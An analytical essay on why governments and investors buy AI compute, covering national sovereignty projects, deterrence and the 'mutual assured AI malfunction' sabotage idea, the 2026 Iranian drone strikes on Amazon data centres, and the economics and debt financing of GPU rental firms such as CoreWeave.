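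Almost no one can afford to train a frontier model. On current trends, the largest final training runs will cost over $1 billion each by 2027. Final runs made up about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, so a country that wanted to compete might need about $10 billion for research compute.

Leicht's main criticism is that many national projects are too big for specialised inference but too small or unfocused for anything else, a position he calls "No Man's Land". The typical plan he saw was for 100,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents within two years, with few security measures, no serious estimate of demand and no plans for ambitious training. Even the top of that range would have been less than 2% of the world's AI compute by mid-2026.

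He expects that a government couldn't easily adapt such a site later, because each goal needs different chips and a different kind of data centre. The experience of American spy agencies supports this view. The United States has most of the world's AI compute, but almost none of it was in buildings the agencies could use for secret work.

His argument about renting now looks weaker. He expected countries with surplus chips to struggle to rent them out profitably, partly because GPU rental prices had been low and unstable. But prices rose about 30% in early 2026, and Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX a large premium for immediate capacity. A government that had bought 100,000 chips in 2025 with no clear purpose could probably have rented them out, which would have greatly reduced its losses even if it still had no strategy.

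Leicht's list also leaves out the popular goal of training a general-purpose model that is good in the national language but much less capable than frontier models. In June 2026, CNAS counted 21 projects training such models from scratch, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024.

### Is partial control worth paying for?

Even if full independence is impossible, defenders of national projects can argue that some domestic compute is better than none. One advantage is bargaining power. Suppose losing access to foreign AI would do a country 100 units of harm, but a domestic fallback would reduce the harm to 40. A foreign government that threatened to cut the country off could then demand concessions worth at most 40, instead of 100. The fallback would be valuable even if the country rarely used it. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this to satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability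 to deny its GPS signal to others in a crisis, and Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite being a US ally.

Countries also learn by running their own systems. A government needs people who can test models, adapt them to local needs and keep the machines working, and it can't train them in the middle of an emergency. Buildings and grid connections also last much longer than chips. Leicht himself says that a country like Germany couldn't suddenly build huge data centres if it changed its mind about AI. But a country can learn most of this from a few thousand chips, so learning is a weak argument for buying 500,000.

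CNAS is right that a national data centre full of Nvidia chips still depends on the United States, but the best reply is that a chip cut-off would take effect slowly. Customers lost Anthropic's models immediately when the company switched them off, whereas if the United States stopped selling chips to a country, the chips already there would keep running for years, along with any open-weight models the country had downloaded. They would gradually fall behind, but the government would have time to negotiate or find another supplier. CSET calls this kind of middle position "partial sovereignty".

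Partial control works best for services that don't need the latest model. An old model can still translate documents or sort through security alerts, but it may be much less useful against an attacker with a newer one.

### India, South Korea and the European Union

India's programme focuses mostly on using AI. The government supports models such as Sarvam's, which are trained on Indian languages for uses including health and education. It is also paying for shared computing capacity through its IndiaAI Mission, which officials justify partly as "tech sovereignty". But much of India's cloud computing still runs on Amazon, Microsoft and Google, according to CSET, and the UAE is financing one of the country's supercomputers. India seems willing to depend on foreign hardware as long as it controls the data and the language models.

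South Korea is more ambitious about models. Its science ministry funds a group of companies to build Korean models from scratch, including A.X K1, which a team led by SK Telecom released for anyone to download. According to the developers' technical report, the model is meant to represent Korean language and culture better and to "reduce reliance on foreign proprietary models". A.X K1 has 519 billion weights, but its main training run took only 73 days on 1,024 to 1,536 Nvidia H200 GPUs, according to CNAS. That is at most 2.7 million chip-hours, or about $8 million at $3 an hour. SK Telecom bought the GPUs itself, while the government provided grants.

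A country therefore wouldn't buy 100,000 chips just to build a national language model on this scale. If South Korea builds the three-gigawatt data centre that Leicht mentions, it will need customers or another use for nearly all of its capacity.

The European Union puts more emphasis on infrastructure. Its InvestAI programme aims to raise €200 billion and set up four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each. Together they would have fewer chips than SpaceX's Colossus 2, which already has about 550,000. The EU would import the chips, and its industry pays roughly twice as much for electricity as American industry.

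European projects look more like support for research and industry, although officials often talk about independence. Spain's minister for digital transformation linked the country's AI work to "technological independence". Spain's 1HealthAI project will spend $97 million on a supercomputer and free support services for companies and research centres working on health. A French government document lists the Adastra supercomputer as part of the country's "strategic autonomy", but the machine's newest section consists of 112 chips from AMD in servers from Hewlett Packard Enterprise, both American companies. France opens Adastra to academic and industrial researchers.

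A European research centre that loses access to an American model could run an open-weight one on machines like these. But the EU would need to plan for that by deciding which public services would get the chips first and keeping copies of the models they would use. Such a plan would be stronger evidence than a minister's speech that the EU is buying compute to protect itself from a cut-off.

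## Deterrence and bargaining power

A government that buys compute for deterrence wants to stop a rival from acting at all, which is more ambitious than using its own data centre to keep working after a foreign supplier cuts it off. Deterrence means making a rival expect to lose more than it gains by acting. Compute might help by supporting a state's existing weapons, helping it build new ones, keeping a rival from gaining a decisive lead, or giving the owner something to withhold.

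### What a deterrent needs

Suppose a rival would gain G from an attack, and the defender could respond in a way that costs the rival C. The rival should hold back if

p × C > G

where p is the rival's estimate of the chance that an effective response will come. For p to be high, the rival has to see that the capability exists, expect it to survive a first strike, and believe that the defender would use it.

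These chances multiply, so a low value for any one of them can make deterrence fail. Suppose a rival would gain 30 by attacking and lose 100 if the defender used the capability. If the rival thinks there is a 90% chance that the capability is real, a 90% chance that it survives and a 50% chance that the defender uses it, the expected loss is about 40 and the rival holds back. If the chance of survival falls to 50%, the expected loss falls to about 22 and the rival attacks.

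A stock of AI chips is fairly visible to rivals, because satellites can photograph a large data centre, its cooling equipment and its power lines. But a rival can't tell from the images whether the chips are being used to design weapons or rank social media posts. The chips are also vulnerable to attack, because the largest clusters sit in a few undefended buildings. Credibility depends on what the owner threatens to do, because chips can hurt an enemy only if the owner uses them to guide weapons or attack networks, or cuts off a customer's access to them.

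A state can also deter by making an attack likely to fail, which reduces G instead of raising C. For example, a government could use its compute to run AI that finds and fixes flaws in its power grid's software before an attacker finds them.

### Supercomputers at the nuclear weapons laboratories

The clearest real example of computing used for deterrence is the supercomputers at the three US nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, so the laboratories simulate ageing warheads. A weapons code divides the warhead into a huge number of small cells. It calculates the pressure, temperature and density in every cell, and the radiation and neutrons passing between cells, at each tiny step in time. Scientists compare the results with records of old tests and with experiments that stop short of a nuclear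 explosion, then judge whether plutonium that has been decaying for forty years would still implode as the warhead's designers intended.

Much of this work runs on Livermore's El Capitan, which has about 44,500 AMD chips and cost roughly $600 million. Venado at Los Alamos is smaller and better suited to AI. It has 2,560 Nvidia chips that each combine an ordinary processor with a GPU from the H100's generation. Los Alamos unveiled it in 2024 for research in fields such as materials science and astrophysics. In 2025 the laboratory moved it to a classified network and installed OpenAI's reasoning models, which scientists at all three laboratories can use.

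Supercomputers that simulate nuclear warheads, such as Venado, deter only indirectly. A rival holds back because of the warheads, and the simulations give both sides reason to think the warheads would work. The computers therefore don't have to survive an attack. If a missile destroyed Venado, American submarines could still launch their own missiles.

Nuclear deterrence needs very little of the world's AI compute. Venado has less than 1% of the capacity of Colossus 1, and even El Capitan has only about 44,000 H100-equivalents. Weapons simulations also rely on 64-bit arithmetic, and an H100 does about 30 times as many 8-bit calculations per second as 64-bit ones. Designers of some newer AI chips have traded away most of the 64-bit speed for more low-precision throughput. Deterrence can explain why a government buys a few specialized machines, but it is a poor reason to buy hundreds of thousands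 of AI chips.

### New military strength and keeping pace

The US military has already run Anthropic's Claude on Amazon's cloud for some intelligence work, according to Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026). *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes more dramatic possibilities: a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's infrastructure, AI that locates nuclear submarines, and missile defences good enough to stop a retaliatory strike. The last two would be especially destabilising because they would weaken the nuclear deterrents that other states rely on.

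The military strength that a given amount of compute provides is hard to estimate. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, propose measuring a country's AI power by its total processing speed and its number of frontier models from recent generations. They compare this to air power, where a few modern jets can beat a larger number of old ones. Their model is a causal diagram that they have not yet turned into a working simulation, so it can't show whether doubling a country's chips would change its enemies' behavior.

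New AI weapons can also fail the visibility condition. A state that shows a rival its best cyberweapon helps the rival fix the flaw the weapon exploits. The state could instead demonstrate its general skill, for instance by publishing test results, but the rival would then have to guess how dangerous the hidden weapons are.

A more modest goal is to keep pace with rivals, which removes much of what they would gain by racing ahead. If AI speeds up AI research, a small lead could grow into a large one, between states as well as between developers. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that a state that falls behind may be unable to catch up while AI continues to accelerate research. For example, if two states started level and one's capabilities grew fourfold a year while the other's grew threefold, the first would be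 about 2.4 times as capable after three years.

It is unclear how close a state's compute must be to its rival's. The United States had about five times as much AI supercomputing capacity as China in 2025. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that China made at most 4% as many AI chips as the United States that year, so it can't close the gap soon with its own production. Better algorithms might partly make up for fewer chips, but they help both sides. Aarne and Petrie point out that the state with more compute can also run more AI researchers to look for them.

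The contest model of research spending leaves out the risk that keeping pace will provoke an attack. If two states each buy chips only to avoid falling behind, each will appear to the other to be trying to pull ahead. A state that expects to lose the race may prefer to attack the other's data centres while it still can.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang center their strategy on "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. They predict that a state making an aggressive bid for AI dominance will expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Rivals have reason to do so because the project's owner could dominate them if it succeeds, and everyone is in danger if the owner loses control of the AI.

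The paper describes a ladder of possible actions:

1. Spies learn what the rival is building, for example by breaking into a developer's internal messages.
2. Hackers or insiders covertly damage a training run by corrupting data, weights or the software that handles faulty GPUs.
3. Attackers openly use cyberattacks to disable cooling systems or nearby power plants.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy the data centre or its power supply.
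5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

In MAIM, rivals deter a state through their ability to sabotage its project, and its cluster is their target. A state that wanted to deter others in this way would spend its money on spies, hackers and perhaps missiles rather than on a large cluster. More chips would help only indirectly, for example by running AI agents that search for weaknesses in a rival's software.

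Under mutual assured destruction, each nuclear power needs weapons that can survive a first strike, but MAIM requires each side's AI projects to remain vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972.

They doubt that fortification would work anyway. No one can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building underground would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. The owner would struggle to cool the machines or add more chips later, and insiders and hackers could still get in. Rivals could also sabotage the site during construction.

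Aarne and Petrie suggest a milder version in which each bloc of states could switch off much of the others' AI compute. Every AI chip would contain a secure processor that needs a regularly renewed licence, and other blocs could refuse to renew it. A state that was falling behind could then demand that the leader slow down or share its technology, without resorting to bombing. But no such system exists, and the leading state would have to install the off switch in its own chips.

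### Would the threat of sabotage work?

Critics of MAIM doubt that states would know when to strike. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue that AI progress is harder to detect than a nuclear missile launch because it is gradual and mostly private. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) adds that a state counting chips and watching buildings could miss a breakthrough in algorithms. It might then attack a harmless project or fail to notice a dangerous one.

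Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They think developers are easy to spy on, and they want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. AI systems might carry out these inspections and report only whether a site was following the rules. In a later reply, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argue that deterrence has never needed perfect information. That seems right, but a government that might hack a rival's laboratory on a suspicion would want much better evidence before bombing it.

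Timing is a related problem. Hendrycks and colleagues are most worried about AI systems doing AI research without human involvement, which they call an "intelligence recursion". David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this would be too late to act, since progress might by then be very fast. An earlier limit would leave more time but would be harder to defend, because AI already does a growing share of the leading laboratories' research. A state that set the limit at any use of AI in this research would have to threaten projects worldwide.

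Sabotage may also only delay a project, because a developer can restart a training run from a saved copy and move it to another site. Delay could be enough if the saboteur can repeat the attack or uses the time to negotiate. But a developer that expects a delay of only a few months may go ahead anyway.

Secrecy also weakens covert sabotage as a deterrent. Such sabotage works best if the victim blames its own bugs, but a state that never learns of an attack won't fear the next one. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that each side's readiness to sabotage has to be common knowledge, so states would have to reveal some of their abilities.

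The most visible threat, a missile strike, is hard to believe between nuclear powers because it could start a war. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that such strikes are probably unnecessary because cyberattacks could do so much damage, and that clear warnings would reduce the danger of escalation. But if cyberattacks failed, a government would have to choose between a strike and doing nothing, and its rival might reasonably bet that it would do nothing. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a more convincing explanation of why large AI projects might attract sabotage than of why the threat of sabotage would stop them.

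### Attacks on data centres in 2026

Data centres came under physical attack soon afterwards, though in an ordinary war. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* reports that Iranian Shahed drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE on 1 March 2026, days after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran. A third Amazon site, in Bahrain, was also damaged. Amazon reported structural damage, power failures and water damage from firefighting, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026).

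Accounts of the first Bahrain strike differ. Amazon said a drone had landed nearby, and RUSI blames debris from a nearby strike, but Iran's Fars News Agency said Iran had targeted the site deliberately. CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) dates this strike to 30 April, which must be wrong because Amazon announced the damage in early March. Iran attacked the Bahrain site again on 21 July and said it did so because Amazon supports US military intelligence. By August, CNN counted at least five data centres that Iran or the United States had attacked in the region, including one in Iran. Hall's *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (2026) reports that data centres in Russia and Ukraine have also been attacked.

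Amazon divides each cloud region into "availability zones", separate groups of data centres, so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. The March attack disabled two of the three zones in the UAE, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Christian (2026) explains in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* that the usual backups failed because several sites went down at once.

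Some of the damage was permanent. In September, Amazon said that it could not restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the UAE, and that it had "exhausted every option" for recovering data that customers had stored only in Bahrain (Geo News, *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres*, 2026). Most customers of the UAE region had resumed work elsewhere, using backups or data they could still reach.

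The attacks show that cheap weapons can disable expensive buildings. Estimates usually put a Shahed drone's price in the tens of thousands of dollars, while the largest AI data centres cost tens of billions. However, the sites hit were general-purpose cloud data centres, and it is unclear how many AI chips they held. Iran also threatened Stargate UAE, a large AI data centre under construction near Abu Dhabi, but Clancy and Naugle found that it had not carried out the threat by June. The attacks are therefore good evidence about the risk to buildings near a hostile country with many drones, but weaker evidence about the risk to a well-defended AI cluster in Texas.

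Owners can improve the chance that some of their chips survive a war by spreading them across several sites. If an owner divides its chips equally among four sites, and each has an independent 50% chance of surviving, there is a 94% chance that at least a quarter of the chips survive. But an enemy that can hit one site can often hit several on the same night, as Iran did, so the true chance is lower. Splitting up the chips also makes it harder to use them for one large training run. The UAE nonetheless plans to spread most of its AI campus across the country and add air defences, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

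A trained model is easier to protect than chips because a government can store copies in several countries and run them wherever it can find working hardware. This protects a service that needs only a few thousand chips, but a government whose threat depends on having a million chips loses that threat if the data centers housing them are destroyed.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for every $100 million insured. They calculate that a long war would move the UAE from first to sixth among ten countries ranked by how profitable a data centre would be there. Iran attacked Amazon's sites partly because of their links to the US military, so hosting American data centres can make a Gulf state a target, even if its government might hope that they would also give the United States a reason to defend it.

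### Withholding compute

Withholding a scarce resource can be a powerful threat. IAPS gives the example of the 1941 American oil embargo against Japan, which produced little oil of its own. But Japan attacked Pearl Harbor about four months later, partly to secure the oil fields of South-East Asia. The embargo weakened Japan but did not deter it, and gave it a reason to act before its reserves ran out.

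Countries that control chip production hold most of the power to withhold AI compute. The United States can restrict exports of Nvidia's chips whether or not its government owns any. A state that only owns chips can switch them off or refuse to rent them out, so buying compute gives it this kind of bargaining power only if others come to depend on its data centres.

Leicht considers whether a country could do this on a large scale and become an "AI oil state", building far more compute than it needs and renting out the rest. In normal times it would earn money and could raise prices by restricting supply, perhaps blaming energy shortages or repairs. It could also supply compute to a large country that had fallen behind in AI and urgently needed it, in return for money or political favours. In a conflict between the United States and China, it could threaten to change sides.

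As a rough yardstick, Leicht notes that a major oil power in the 2010s produced about 5% of the world's oil. A country seeking similar power from AI compute might need a larger share, because there is no equivalent of OPEC, the oil producers' cartel, to coordinate cuts, or a smaller one, because users can't store processing time for an emergency. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also think a single-digit share could do real harm if the country could credibly take it offline.

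The world had about 30 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, so a 5% share would be 1.5 million, nearly as much as OpenAI used at the end of 2025. Leicht's best case for the UAE was about 2 million by the end of 2026, but the country looks likely to fall far short of that. The first 200 megawatts of its campus, due this year, would hold only about 180,000 at OpenAI's 2025 ratio of chips to power, or 0.6% of the world total. Leicht expected the European Union's gigafactories and France's larger projects to reach perhaps 2% together in early 2027.

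Even a 5% share might give less power over the whole market than the comparison with oil suggests. World oil output changes by only a few per cent in most years, while the world's AI computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in one year. At that rate, new chips would replace a lost 5% in about 20 days. The threat would be much more serious for a single tenant, such as a developer that had put most of its compute in one country and couldn't find replacement chips during a shortage.

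Changing sides could matter more. If China still has about 15% of the world's AI compute, or about 4.5 million H100-equivalents, another 2 million would increase its supply by nearly half. But the United States would have strong reasons to prevent this, and could cut off spare parts and software updates, sabotage the data centre or bomb it. American companies that operate such sites could also lock the machines before leaving.

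The main objection is that AI oil states would have to import their chips. Saudi Arabia can keep pumping its own oil after a dispute with a customer, but the UAE can't make Nvidia GPUs. Leicht accepts that a country that misused its imported chips in normal times would be committing "strategic suicide". It could make its threat only once and would have to do so quickly, because without new chips its 5% share would shrink to less than 2% within a year if total compute kept growing at its recent rate.

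Bargaining has so far mostly favoured the supplier. To get American chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in data centres in the United States, according to The Straits Times. The UAE does gain some leverage once data centres are built on its territory, because a company with billions of dollars in fixed equipment there is easier to tax, inspect and pressure than one that serves customers from abroad. But this leverage only covers what happens inside the host country's borders, and is far weaker than a major oil exporter's influence over other countries.

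## Rental income and borrowing against chips

Most owners who rent out chips just want the income, unlike an AI oil state, which would rent out compute to gain influence. These owners make money if the rent exceeds the cost of the chips, buildings and borrowing. They don't have to run a service, train a model or guess which developer will win.

### Finding the tenant first

A GPU cloud company usually finds a tenant before it buys the chips. The tenant signs an offtake contract, a long-term promise to pay for computing capacity. The company shows this contract to lenders, who advance most of the price of the hardware. Once the chips are running, the tenant's payments cover the operating costs and the loan, and the company keeps the rest.

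Under a typical contract, the tenant pays for the capacity it has reserved even if it leaves the chips idle. The tenant therefore bears the risk of low demand from its own users, and the owner bears the risk that the tenant won't pay.

CoreWeave is the best-documented example because it has to publish its accounts. Its revenue rose from $229 million in 2023 to $5.1 billion in 2025, according to its annual report (CoreWeave, 2026). In September 2025, OpenAI placed an order worth up to $6.5 billion through May 2031, and Meta placed one worth up to $14.2 billion through the end of 2031. Long-term customer commitments supplied 98% of revenue in the first quarter of 2026, according to CoreWeave's *Form 10-Q* (2026). The company then had $98.8 billion of signed business still to deliver, a quarter of it more than four years away.

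CoreWeave generally orders only the equipment it needs to fulfil its contracts. Its motive is clearly rental income, since it would buy very little without tenants. Its orders therefore mostly reflect its customers' plans. A large CoreWeave purchase is evidence that Microsoft or OpenAI wants compute, but only weak evidence of what CoreWeave itself expects from AI.

### The break-even rent

Suppose a GPU costs $40,000 installed, lasts five years and costs $3,000 a year to run. The investor wants a 10% annual return. The level yearly payment that returns $40,000 over five years at 10% is:

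40,000 × 0.10 / (1 − 1.10^−5) ≈ $10,552

Running costs bring the total to $13,552 a year. At 80% utilisation, meaning that customers pay for 80% of the year's 8,760 hours, the investor sells 7,008 hours and needs $1.93 for each. At 40% utilisation, the investor needs $3.87 for each hour sold.

If the investor can sell the chip for $10,000 at the end, that money is worth about $6,200 today. The rent then has to recover only $33,800 of the purchase price, and the break-even falls to about $1.70. The same method shows how much the other assumptions matter:

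| Case | Break-even rent per hour |
| --- | --- |
| Starting point | $1.93 |
| 40% utilisation | $3.87 |
| Tenant pays for every hour | $1.55 |
| $10,000 residual value | $1.70 |
| Chip lasts three years instead of five | $2.72 |
| Investor needs a 7% return | $1.82 |
| Investor needs a 15% return | $2.13 |

Unrented hours raise the break-even rental price the most, which is why owners want offtake contracts, in which customers commit to buying capacity in advance. The chip's lifespan has the next largest effect. Shortening it by two years adds 79 cents to the break-even price, while raising the required return from 7% to 15% adds only 31 cents.

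### What borrowing adds

Suppose a tenant agrees to pay $1.60 for every hour of the five years. After running costs, the chip earns $11,016 a year, a return of just under 12% on $40,000.

Suppose the investor puts in only $8,000 and borrows the other $32,000 at 8%. Repaying the loan over five years takes $8,015 a year and leaves the investor about $3,000 a year, an annual return of around 25% on the $8,000. The return is higher because the chips earn nearly 12% and the lender charges 8%, so the investor keeps the difference on the borrowed $32,000.

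Borrowing magnifies losses as well. If the rent were 10% lower, at $1.44, the investor would recover the $8,000 over five years but make no profit. Below about $1.26, the rent would not cover the loan payments.

### CoreWeave's loans

CoreWeave finances much of its hardware with delayed draw term loans, which let it borrow in stages as it installs equipment. It sets up a subsidiary for each project to hold the chips and the customer's contract, and the lenders get first claim on both. The rent pays the loan down over time, and CoreWeave can take out any cash left over.

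| Date agreed | Maximum loan | Effective interest rate, March 2026 | Final repayment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2023 | $2.3 billion | 15% | March 2028 |
| May 2024 | $7.6 billion | 11% | August 2030 |
| July 2025 | $2.6 billion | 9% | August 2030 |
| September 2025 | $3.0 billion | 9% | March 2031 |
| March 2026 | $8.5 billion | 7% | March 2032 |

Most of this borrowing has floating rates, so the differences mainly reflect how much lenders charge above the benchmark rate. CoreWeave paid 4 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark for overnight loans in dollars, on the July 2025 loan it raised to serve OpenAI. It pays 2.25 points above SOFR on the floating part of the March 2026 loan.

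The March 2026 loan was also the strictest test of whether lenders trust the collateral. CoreWeave guaranteed the earlier loans in full, but if the subsidiary defaults on this one, the lenders can claim only the subsidiary's assets, with narrow exceptions. They still charged less than on the earlier loans, presumably because they relied more on the customer's promise to pay than on CoreWeave's. The rating agency Moody's rated the loan A3, well inside investment grade (the range where agencies think default is unlikely). *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on Landmark $8.5B Financing Facility* (2026), by Kirkland & Ellis, the law firm that worked on the deal, calls the loan the first of its kind to get such a rating.

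The lenders also asked for a lot of protection. They cap the loan based on the equipment's price and the rent they expect it to earn. The subsidiary must hold about three months of loan payments and operating expenses in cash, and hedge against changes in interest rates and power prices. It must start repaying by a set date, even for data centres that open late.

In May 2026 CoreWeave arranged another $3.1 billion, this time as a loan that investors can trade. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $3.1 Billion Loan Facility* (2026) describes this as a way to reach many more investors. Funds with no particular knowledge of AI can therefore also end up bearing the risk.

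CoreWeave's debt grew from $21.6 billion at the end of 2025 to $46.9 billion nine months later. Dina (2026), in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*, reports that interest cost the company $846 million in the third quarter, about four times its operating income, and that it lost $709 million. It had $132.5 billion of business under contract by then, but it has to pay for the chips first. In 2025 it spent $4.4 billion on interest and repayments, while its operations brought in about $3.9 billion before interest. So it needed to raise more money to service its existing debt as well as to buy $10.3 billion of new equipment.

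Customers increasingly supply some of that money. In the third quarter of 2026 they advanced CoreWeave $2.1 billion, more than its operating cash flow (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*). CoreWeave expected about $9 billion more in prepayments and deposits over the following three months. Prepayments are cheaper than bonds, but CoreWeave will already have spent the cash by the time it delivers the service, and it can't use the same money to repay its lenders.

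### If the tenant stops paying

Microsoft provided 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. In the first quarter of 2026, CoreWeave's largest customer provided 45% and the next largest 20%. Relying less on one customer doesn't necessarily make CoreWeave's loans safer, because Microsoft can easily pay its bills from its other businesses, while OpenAI still depends on investors.

If a tenant fails, the lender can usually still be repaid as long as other companies want the chips. Suppose the tenant in the example goes bankrupt after three years, when the investor still owes about $14,300 per chip. If the investor finds new tenants for 80% of the hours at the old rent of $1.60, the income just covers the remaining payments. But if rents fell in line with the 30% yearly gain in chips' cost-effectiveness, the old chip would earn only 73 cents an hour. The lender would then recover roughly a quarter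 of the debt over the next two years, plus whatever the chip sold for afterward.

Rents for AI chips have not fallen steadily, and they rose in early 2026. If a tenant keeps paying until the loan is repaid, the owner bears the loss from obsolescence, and the lender is exposed to it only after a default. The danger for lenders is that a slump in demand for AI would bankrupt tenants and push rents down at the same time.

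Seizing the chips may not be simple, either. CoreWeave leases all the data centres it currently uses, so a lender that took over the servers would have to pay the landlord or move them somewhere else with enough power and cooling. The leases are also a risk for CoreWeave, because they had an average of 11 years left in March 2026, while every customer contract it had signed by then would end within seven. As those contracts end, CoreWeave will have to find new customers, and probably new chips, or pay rent on empty buildings.

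### Guarantees from large companies

Small borrowers can get cheaper loans if a large cloud company agrees to cover their losses. In August 2025, Google guaranteed about $3.2 billion of the rent that Fluidstack, a young GPU cloud company, owed to TeraWulf, a bitcoin miner that had moved into AI data centres. TeraWulf could then borrow against Google's credit instead of Fluidstack's. Google received the right to buy shares that would give it about 14% of TeraWulf.

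Meta used a different kind of guarantee for its Hyperion campus in Louisiana. In October 2025, funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl took 80% of a $27 billion joint venture, and Meta leased the buildings for an initial four years with options to extend. Because four years of rent could not repay the investors, Meta promised to compensate the venture under certain conditions if Meta left during the first 16 years and the campus had lost too much value.

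These guarantees protect lenders well against the failure of a single start-up, since Google and Meta could pay out of their advertising revenue even if AI earned them less than they expected. But the same few companies have promised rent to many other landlords, so a lender with ten loans guaranteed by three hyperscalers is less diversified than the number of loans suggests.

### Chip makers that fund their customers

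In vendor financing, a manufacturer helps customers pay for its products by lending them money, buying their shares or promising to rent what they can't sell. CoreWeave has received all three kinds of help from its suppliers. Equipment makers were financing $4.7 billion of its hardware in March 2026. Nvidia bought 23 million new CoreWeave shares for $2 billion in January 2026. Under a $6.3 billion agreement from September 2025, Nvidia must also pay, through April 2032, for any capacity that CoreWeave can't sell to other customers.

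The accounting makes these deals look better than they are. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a developer, which uses all of it to buy chips that cost the chip maker $3 billion to make. The chip maker reports $10 billion in sales and $7 billion in gross profit. But the $10 billion was its own money, so it has spent $3 billion on manufacturing in exchange for shares in a risky company. If the shares become worthless, it will have received nothing for the chips.

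Critics argue that vendor financing inflates demand, because the chip maker's sales include orders that would not exist without its own money. Other investors may take those sales as evidence that AI is booming and fund even more data centres. The chip maker also takes on more risk, because a slump would cut its sales and the value of its investments at the same time. Telecoms equipment makers had similar problems around 2000. Lucent, for example, lent heavily to young phone companies, including Winstar, and suffered large losses when many of them went bankrupt.

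The main reply is that customers with good prospects can still be short of cash until the rent comes in. Banks had little experience valuing GPUs in 2023, which is presumably one reason CoreWeave's first big loan was so expensive. Nvidia knows more than a bank about how long its chips will stay useful and who else might want them, so it can sensibly take risks that a bank would refuse. If tenants pay the rent, the financing has sped up a purchase that made sense anyway.

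Which side is right depends on what the customer would have done without the help. CoreWeave planned to spend $37–39 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, and Nvidia's $2 billion investment covered only about 5% of that. But if each dollar of the investor's own money supports five dollars of hardware, as in the worked example, the investment could have supported $10 billion of purchases, or about a quarter of the year's planned spending. That is large enough to matter, though CoreWeave could surely have sold some of the shares to someone else.

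The chip shortage weakens the criticism for now. While Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, funding one customer mostly changes who gets the chips, not how many it sells. The same investments would inflate its sales much more once supply caught up with demand.

Nvidia has also made smaller commitments than its announcements suggested. In September 2025 it announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. The two companies never turned this into a binding contract. In early 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy $30 billion of OpenAI shares instead, so the original $100 billion was a poor guide to future chip orders.

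Some customers also acquire a stake in the company they rent compute from. CoreWeave gave one customer $350 million of its shares when they signed a contract in March 2025. According to CoreWeave, the trading firm Jane Street expanded its business with the company in early 2026 and then invested $1 billion in it. Such a customer has a financial reason to sign besides needing the compute, so its contract is slightly weaker evidence of that need.

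### What investment funds want

Sovereign wealth funds invest a government's money, usually to earn a return for future budgets. GIC, which manages much of Singapore's reserves, says it aims for good long-term returns above global inflation. In October 2024 it joined the Canadian pension investor CPP Investments and the data centre company Equinix in a venture to raise more than $15 billion for large data centres in the United States. GIC and CPP Investments each agreed to take a 37.5% stake. GIC's stated financial aim is easy to believe here, because the venture does not secure Singapore's own supply of compute.

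Private equity firms buy companies with their clients' money and a lot of debt, and usually hope to sell them later for more. Blackstone led the purchase of AirTrunk, an Asia-Pacific data centre operator, in a deal announced in September 2024 that valued it at over A$24 billion. Blackstone's president, Jon Gray, said the firm wanted to be the world's leading investor in digital infrastructure. This doesn't explain why it wants that position, but Blackstone earns fees for managing money and a share of the profits, so it stands to gain a lot from more deals of this kind.

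Both deals were for buildings and power connections, which outlast several generations of chips. Funds that want a steady income have less reason to own GPUs, but they can lend against them and be repaid within five or six years. Blackstone did this too, as one of the lead lenders on CoreWeave's 2024 loan at 11%. If the chip in the break-even example wears out or becomes obsolete in three years, a fund that owns it loses heavily, but a lender loses nothing as long as the tenant keeps paying.

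### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

In August 2026, CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, described its capacity as "sold out" (Gerut, 2026, *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity*). In October its shares lost more than 40% of their value amid fears of an AI bubble, according to an Austrian news report (trend, 2026, *CoreWeave übertrifft Umsatzprognosen deutlich*). The slide stopped in November after CoreWeave published better results than analysts expected (Wheatley, 2026, *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*).

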